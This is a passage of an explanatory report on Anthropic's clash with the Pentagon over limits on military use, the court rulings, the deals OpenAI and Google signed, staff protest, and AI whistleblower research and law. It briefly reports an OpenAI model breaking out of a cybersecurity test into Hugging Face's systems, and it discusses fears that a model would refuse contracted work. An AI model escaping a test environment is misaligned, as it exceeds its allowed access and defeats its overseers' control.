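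In his emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mostly practical reasons for keeping the limits. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic objected on moral grounds too, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

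Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", praised Claude, and said other vendors had never raised such objections. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon or its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin pointed out in her order that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

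Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March.

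Anthropic could lose much more money from the punishment than the contract was worth. The company told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the most it could have earned from the two-year agreement. Anthropic had an interest in making the damage look large, but more than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model.

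The government's lawyers later defended a narrower restriction than the one in Hegseth's post. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work. Under a general licence, they could also use it to help write software for a military system. Customers who started looking for another supplier in the first week could not have known this. As with OpenAI's warnings about equity, a threat can affect behaviour even if nobody fully carries it out.

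### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a military system.

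Much of her reasoning depends on what Anthropic can do to a model once the Pentagon has it. Neither side disputed that the company cannot see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a deployed model. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. The Pentagon's conduct made that hard to believe. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memo calling Anthropic hostile, yet on the day the letter arrived he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

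The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which in April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing financial harm "to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

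On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The second law covers "any person" who might disrupt or manipulate a system, and the majority held that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions. But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. They also rejected the retaliation claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms.

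Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her objection seems strong, because a saboteur hides what the product will do, whereas Anthropic wrote its limits into a contract and argued about them for months. The majority could answer that a commander whose software stops working has the same problem whether or not the contractor disclosed its limits.

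The two courts agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic can't access a model running on a military network, but it trains the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch crude changes, but no set of test prompts can rule out a refusal in an untested situation. The evidence that Claude had failed the military was mixed. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the government, mentions refusals involving threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence. Lin discusses refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

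If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott are unlawful. A company that refused a similar demand would then risk losing its military business, but the government could not lawfully take away its other customers. This R is much smaller than the one Hegseth announced.

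Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would grant the request, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The September decision remains the latest ruling.

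### Who should decide on military use

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts enforce them. Amodei doesn't answer to voters. If Congress has allowed a kind of surveillance and a software company forbids it, the company has in effect overruled Congress. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if a supplier refused to let its software help defend an ally.

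Suppliers' limits also create practical problems for the military. A commander who relies on several suppliers can't keep track of which of them objects to what. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted a role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Michael was describing an offer to make exceptions, but having to wait for a vendor's approval during a missile attack would still be a problem.

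One argument for Anthropic's side is freedom of contract. Drug companies refuse to sell their products for executions, which are lawful in many American states, and few people think this gives them a veto over criminal justice. A manufacturer also knows its product's failings. If an engine's maker says it is unsafe above a certain temperature, a lawful order to run it hotter doesn't make it safe.

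Limiting AI to lawful uses also rules out less than it seems to. American agencies can buy location data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and AI could combine these purchases into a detailed record of millions of people's lives. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether a new use is lawful. A supplier that promises to support every lawful use has therefore, in practice, promised to support whatever the customer's lawyers approve, at least until a court disagrees. Australian officials, for example, insisted for years that Robodebt was lawful when it wasn't.

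Anthropic's position is also weak in one respect, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and so could not have known whether anyone was breaking the two rules. The rules would have worked mainly by giving officers a reason to hesitate and giving Anthropic grounds to complain if a violation was discovered.

The two arguments are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere and the supplier loses only the sale. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The arguments conflict when there is no other supplier. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary that draws partly on private sources, thezvi says that Claude Gov was the only large language model in successful use on classified networks at the time. If so, the word "veto" was partly accurate for the few months it would take to install a replacement.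 That would not justify trying to stop private companies from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

The Pentagon soon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The day before, Sam Altman had told staff that the company was seeking a contract with the same safeguards Anthropic wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

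Under the extract that OpenAI published, the Pentagon could use the company's system for all lawful purposes, but the system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After several days of criticism, OpenAI announced an added clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. It also said it would run its own safeguards in the cloud, with security-cleared staff involved.

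OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limit. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked, and later apologised for the memo's tone.

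Google followed in April with an agreement that, The Information reported, allowed "any lawful government purpose" and stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement reportedly gave Google no right to veto lawful operations and required it to help adjust its safety filters if the government asked. Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight.

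| | Anthropic's policy before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement, as published | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with restrictions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | No intentional domestic surveillance | Not an intended use |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited where existing rules require human control | Not an intended use without human oversight |
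| Company's means of control | The contract only | The contract, cloud safeguards and cleared staff | No veto, and a duty to help adjust filters |

On paper, OpenAI had more technical control than Anthropic, so the stricter wording may not have given better protection. Outsiders would need the full contracts to compare the two properly. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection later signed similar agreements with the Pentagon.

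One document suggests that the Pentagon also wanted models that would object less. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports on contract papers he obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, which asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told him that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document and later withdrew the confirmation.

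According to Punto Informatico, Biddle had asked only for completed contracts, and nothing on the document marked it as a draft. But agencies sometimes release the wrong version of a file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the full contract could disprove it. If OpenAI's account is right, it refused one of the Pentagon's terms and still kept the business. The phrase may also be less sinister than it sounds, since an intelligence analyst needs a model that will summarise an intercepted message even if it mentions a bomb.

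### The letters

While Anthropic was still negotiating, employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and refuse the same two uses as Anthropic. Early on, The Decoder counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. More than 100 people who worked on AI at Google separately asked Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, to adopt Anthropic's two limits.

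The open letter's reasoning was sound. The Pentagon can easily exclude one supplier if others will do the work, but it could hardly exclude every leading AI company at once, so a company that expects its rivals to refuse faces a lower q. But that company could also win all of the business by being the only one to agree, which gives each company a reason to agree even if all of them would prefer that none did. A letter from staff doesn't bind a chief executive, and OpenAI signed its agreement almost at once.

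In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of their employers. In a brief, 38 people in the industry warned Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI, and she cited it when she found that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking. These employees didn't change their own companies' contracts, but they may have helped make it slightly safer for the next company to refuse.

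Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI answered that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Union organising and resignations at DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, is based in London. About 200 of its staff signed a letter in 2024 asking it to end military contracts. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 people there were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its pledge on weapons. In May 2026, soon after the classified contract, organisers announced that members had voted to seek recognition for that union and another, Unite.

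A union could make refusal less risky for staff in ways a petition can't. It can collect dues before a dispute, pay for lawyers, and organise a lawful strike in which no individual has to step forward first. In Britain, a lawful strike has to concern matters such as working conditions or duties, so it is harder to organise one over a company's customers than over pay. The DeepMind union drive has not led to any known change in a military contract.

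Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried from inside the company to stop Google signing the contract. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, his first-person account, describes how he raised his concerns with Dean, looked for allies among well-known AI scientists at a conference, and tried to make signing cause more trouble for Google internally. In his own time, he drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it, then messaged Google's chief executive. By his account, nobody evaluated the framework, and Google signed quietly after senior managers had insisted that it wouldn't give in. Turner lost the argument, and the managers he criticises may remember it differently.

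Dean, who had signed a brief supporting Anthropic, had some sympathy for him. Dean's case shows that a senior person can publicly back a principle without being able, or perhaps willing, to hold his own employer to it. According to Turner, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That is hard to reconcile with the passages Google deleted in 2025, unless he meant the broader commitment to weigh benefits against harms.

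Given Hegseth's January order, the Pentagon would quite likely have rejected Turner's framework even if Google had adopted it. Turner considers this objection, but it doesn't show that the effort was pointless, because Google could then have declined the classified work and kept its other government business, as it had done in 2018.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had joined the company in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and began to doubt it when she learned about Nimbus. The day after Google announced the classified contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human". This is also her own account. She objected to more than the contract, having come to think that the race to deploy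 general-purpose AI would do more harm than good.

### Signing, stopping work and leaving

Signing a letter carries little risk when many colleagues sign too. Signatories keep their pay and some influence, and may feel that they have done their part. Google tolerated the Maven petition but dismissed the people who occupied its offices over Nimbus, so staff in 2026 had good reason to think that they could voice objections safely but might lose their jobs for disruptive protest.

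People who want to refuse work need a specific task to refuse. The nine engineers in 2018 could refuse to build the air gap, and the Maven team could in principle have refused to train its software. In 2026 the military was buying much the same general models as everyone else. An engineer who makes Gemini, Google's main model, better at reading long documents improves it for both hospitals and target analysts, and no manager has to tell her to work on weapons. Liguori worked on electrical grids, so she had no military instruction to disobey. This may be why she stopped work altogether and then left, though she doesn't describe it that way.

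Anyone who can afford to leave can do so, but a company can usually replace one researcher. Turner spent months on meetings and drafts before he left, which suggests that he saw leaving as a last resort. Liguori waited about six months after the contract before leaving. Neither account shows how many of Turner's and Liguori's colleagues shared their views but stayed because of a mortgage, a visa or a hope of doing more good inside.

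| Case | What staff did | Reported cost to them | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed and about a dozen resigned | Little for those who signed | Google let the contract lapse |
| Air gap, 2018 | Nine engineers refused to build it | No reported dismissals | Google postponed it |
| Nimbus, 2024 | Sit-ins at two offices | Nine arrests and about 50 dismissals | The contract continued |
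| OpenAI, 2026 | Dozens signed and a senior manager resigned | The manager gave up her job | OpenAI added a clause on surveillance |
| Google, 2026 | Letters, a union vote and resignations | Those who resigned gave up their jobs | Google signed, with no known change since |

Maven is the only fairly clear case of staff ending a contract. OpenAI changed its agreement within days, but customers, journalists and politicians were complaining at the same time as its employees. Kalinowski resigned after the company announced the change, so her departure can't have caused it.

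### Why so few companies can't settle the causes

Market position seems to explain only part of what happened in 2026. Google signed, although it was richer than Anthropic and depended less on any one customer. Still, having a product the government badly wanted may have made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. In April, while the designation was still in dispute, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. A weaker company might not have got those meetings.

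Staff leverage doesn't explain the difference either. Google's employees organised more visibly than Anthropic's, but Anthropic refused. Perhaps Anthropic's staff had no need to protest because their managers agreed with them, or perhaps the managers refused partly because they knew many staff would otherwise leave. These two explanations would look the same from outside. Anthropic's founders also set it up to focus on AI safety, so it probably attracted people with a higher M at every level.

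With only one company refusing and two accepting, many irrelevant traits could look like the cause. Suppose each company independently has a 50% chance of having some irrelevant trait. There are eight equally likely patterns across the three companies, and in two of them Anthropic differs from both of the others. About a quarter of irrelevant traits would therefore fit the outcome perfectly, so someone who listed 20 could expect about five to look like convincing explanations by chance.

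The decisions weren't independent, either. OpenAI agreed when Anthropic was about to lose its place, which made the business more attractive. By April Google had seen the government try to cut a competitor off from its customers and a judge suspend the attempt. Each company that signed made it easier for the Pentagon to do without the ones that hadn't. Adding Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon to the list wouldn't help much, because they decided even later and were influenced by the same events.

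Comparing Google's responses to Maven and the classified contract avoids some of these problems, since the company's size and much of its culture stayed the same. But in the eight years between them, Google dropped its pledge on weapons, dismissed the Nimbus protesters, and came to see AI as its main business. It also faced a government that was willing to punish refusal. A comparison over a shorter period would be better. If Turner is right that senior managers were still promising early in 2026 not to give in, their internal messages from the weeks before Google signed could show whether they changed their minds because of the threat to Anthropic, the loss of business to OpenAI, or something else.

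## Whistleblowing

Alex Turner argued against Google's classified contract inside the company, lost the argument and left. Staff in his position can also become whistleblowers, insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who may be able to act on it. A whistleblower may keep doing the work in the meantime, so reporting is compatible with compliance. Reporting can also prevent harm that refusal often can't, because an employer can usually give a refused task to someone else, while a regulator may be able to stop the whole project.

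### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to advise governments on setting up an office for AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, so the findings apply to AI companies only by analogy.

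Each case typically took 90 minutes to three hours of reading, mostly interviews and news reports. Beri filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the outcome, and marked a field as unclear if the sources didn't settle it. Many of the results are therefore ranges, where the lower figure counts only the clear cases and the higher one adds all the unclear ones. For example, between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers (57–67%) suffered retaliation.

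The whistleblowers were 45 on average and typically held mid-level or senior jobs in large organisations. Between a fifth and a third had taken part in the wrongdoing, so some people who carry out harmful instructions report them later. The table shows how many of the 30 had each motive for reporting, and how many had to overcome each deterrent.

| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
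| Motive: moral concern | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Motive: a grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Motive: money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Deterrent: social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Deterrent: fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Deterrent: doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and 27% had a financial one. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled, and Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case and looking at what the whistleblower stood to gain. They also cite a 2010 study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they had sued under a law that pays rewards. But that study also relied on self-reports. Beri did not record a moral motive as absent in any of the 30 cases, perhaps because news reports can rarely show that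 someone had none.

The retaliation was often severe. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half and helped those of at least 17%. Only four tried to stay anonymous, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were identified.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had reported outside it. Some of this shift may come from the choice of cases, since whistleblowers rarely become famous if a manager fixes the problem after their first report. However, Beri and Baker cite an earlier study without this bias that found the same shift from internal to external reporting.

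### What separates reporters from the silent

A sample that contains only whistleblowers can't show why they reported wrongdoing and others didn't. Suppose 1,000 people learn of serious wrongdoing, 870 of them think it is wrong, and 30 report it. Even if moral concern had no effect on who reported it, about 26 of the 30 would think it was wrong, which is the number in the study. To find out whether moral concern matters, a researcher would need to know how common it was among the 970 who didn't report it.

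Beri and Baker acknowledge this. They collected what they could about colleagues who knew and did not report, but the information was too thin to publish. Their cases also leave out people whose reports achieved nothing. Fame may distort the rate of retaliation in either direction, because a dramatic dismissal makes a better story, but an anonymous whistleblower who escapes punishment may never appear on a list.

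Studies that compare reporters with non-reporters avoid the first problem. In 2005 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Some studies asked people whether they would report wrongdoing, and others asked witnesses of wrongdoing whether they had reported it. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing all predicted intentions better than they predicted actual reports.

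People who expected retaliation said they were less willing to report wrongdoing, but the expectation had little relation to who had actually reported it. This doesn't prove that threats fail to silence people, because researchers usually asked about the threat afterwards, when those who had reported might already have suffered retaliation. That experience could have made them rate the threat higher, hiding a tendency for less frightened people to report. The mismatch is still a reason to distrust surveys of intentions. So is the result of an experiment in Amsterdam, where 64.5% of students who only read about the experiment predicted that they would report the experimenter, but only 9.4% of those who took part did.

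### What rewards do

In a 2010 study, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who had brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

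The study also gives some of the best evidence on rewards. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry can often use the law. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of laboratory experiments which also found that rewards make people more likely to report.

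Only 27% of the 30 whistleblowers had a financial motive, but this is weak evidence that money is unimportant, since only four of them used a procedure that could have paid them. On the other hand, payment might crowd out moral motives by making a report look mercenary. The 2023 review found conflicting evidence on this.

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, with higher shares if the penalties are low. Higher shares make sense because the maximum penalty under California's main law on advanced AI is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI. A reward on the SEC's terms would persuade few people in his position who weren't already willing to report.

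### What AI staff know about their own channels

Most whistleblowers raise the problem with their employer first. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, cites the SEC's finding that three quarters of the whistleblowers it rewarded in 2021 had first reported internally. Whistleblowing at AI companies therefore depends a good deal on whether staff know how to report a problem and trust the people who receive the report.

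AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and concluded that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider said managers automatically learned who had attended training on how to report. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected using them to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."

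These accounts are plausible, but AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how many shared these views. People already worried about their employer are probably more willing than others to talk to such an organisation. The accounts are therefore better evidence that some AI staff distrust their reporting channels than of how common this distrust is.

Outsiders can't easily check the channels. When AIWI compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, all six had disclosed that they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, after the scandal over its exit agreements. None of them published how many reports it received, what it did about them, or how many of the people who reported were still there a year later. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, about half published statistics on their cases.

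In its policy, OpenAI promises an anonymous hotline and no retaliation, and says that staff may go to government agencies. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy to a designated officer, protection for those who reported them, and a route to the board. Google's code of conduct also forbids retaliation. Large companies in other industries make much the same promises. The studies of ethics codes described earlier suggest that a code has little effect unless staff believe the employer enforces it.

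An internal channel may receive few reports because conduct is good or because people are afraid to use it. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, in which companies with more reports went on to pay fewer and smaller government fines. This doesn't show that the reports prevented the fines, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws, but it is a reason to doubt that few reports mean good conduct.

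### The dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026

The most prominent recent dispute over retaliation at an AI company is about a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues, citing the Wall Street Journal, report that the dismissal came within weeks of her raising concerns about child safety and objecting to the launch of a planned "adult mode", which she considered risky. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

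The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the objection led to the dismissal. Suppose a large company dismisses 6% of its staff each year for reasons unrelated to anything they have said, and 200 employees raise a safety objection. About 1% of them, or two people, would lose their jobs within two months of objecting by coincidence, and their cases would look much like this one from the outside.

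Better evidence would be the date of the discrimination complaint, who decided on the dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other senior people over similar complaints, but none of that is public. The two explanations could also both be true, since a company can have a genuine complaint about an executive and pursue it more eagerly because she has been obstructive about a launch.

Colleagues who suspect retaliation will raise their estimate of q even if OpenAI is telling the truth. The company can't easily correct them, because it would have to publish the details of a personnel complaint.

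### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American state law written to protect whistleblowers at companies that build the most powerful AI models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, noted that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. Employees at other companies may therefore not know whether the law applies to their employer.

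Under SB 53, any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, including violations of SB 53 itself, such as misleading the public about catastrophic risks or failing to report a serious incident. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report a developer that breaks its own rules. This is a real gain, because many of AI companies' safety promises used to be voluntary.

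The second group, "covered employees", can also report a danger that breaks no law. These are people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks that this definition could cover anyone whose work relates to safety or information security, or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

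The danger must also be catastrophic. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

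This leaves out most of the harmful instructions in earlier sections. As LawAI points out, a cyberattack or killing that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't count, however large. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count either. An engineer who objects to a surveillance contract would have to show a violation of the law, which the company and the government usually deny.

Even a danger of the right type may be too small for whistleblower protections to apply. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues consider what would have happened if an employee had foreseen this and told a government body. SB 53 would have protected her only if she was a covered employee and had reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and few people could have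 predicted either.

Those who do qualify get fairly strong protection. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to the press. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule is valuable in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where both sides can give a credible account. But the executive's concerns about an adult product were probably not about a catastrophic risk, so to qualify she would have needed to believe that the launch broke a law.

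Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell directors about reports every quarter, excluding any director a report accuses. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but supports its protection of internal reports and the duty to tell staff about their rights. The monthly updates address one of the deterrents in the 30 cases, the doubt that anyone would act.

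The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI contrasts with the $1 million limit for other violations of SB 53. That fine is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, so the deterrent depends on whether she has the money and patience to sue. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

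From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised summary of reports from covered employees. This could provide the first official count of how often safety staff at these companies report to the authorities, but it will not show how many had reason to report and did not.

### Europe and the proposed federal law

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a much wider group, including employees, former employees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. Protecting relatives could matter in AI because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in the industry, as LawAI notes.

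The EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and can report through their employer's channel or to a public authority. They can also go public if the authorities don't respond in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The directive covers violations and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, but it doesn't protect reports of dangers unconnected to EU law. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

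In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would drop the requirement that whistleblowers point to a violation. It would protect people who report AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has used the "substantial and specific" danger standard for civil servants for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe.

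The bill offers no reward. But according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would give people up to six years to complain and stop employers from forcing them into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published a letter of support from 22 groups, which wrote that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

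Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. In late September Grassley had tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes several other bills that failed this way in the Senate's last week before the election campaign. The version proposed for the annual defence bill may have a better chance, because Congress nearly always passes that bill. Lawmakers were still fighting over the defence bill's contents at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When a new Congress takes over in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

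Another federal proposal could weaken California's law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety rules for the largest models with federal ones. If the duties California places on companies disappeared, employees could no longer report a company for breaking them and would depend on whatever protection the federal law offered. The White House has also opposed state bills directly. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after a hostile letter from the administration (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

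### Government staff and federal contractors

Some people who use AI for the government already have protections that AI company staff lack. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants who report illegality, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to the public. A benefits official who thinks a fraud-detection model will leave sick people without income could therefore report the danger even if the model breaks no law. The act doesn't cover soldiers or intelligence agency staff, who have separate and narrower channels, mainly inspectors general and committees of Congress.

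A less familiar law protects employees of federal contractors who report similar dangers to Congress, an inspector general or the official who oversees the contract. It doesn't cover work for the intelligence agencies. An engineer at an AI company with a civilian government contract may therefore have more protection than a colleague who builds the same model for private customers. She may not know this, because the law doesn't mention AI.

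| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | Employees | Violations of law | Government, managers |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers |
| New York, general law | Employees and individual contractors | Violations, substantial and specific dangers | Managers, public bodies |
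| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public |
| US federal law | Most civil servants, contractors' employees | Violations, substantial and specific dangers | Inspectors general, Congress and others |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Violations, security weaknesses, substantial and specific dangers | Employer, government |

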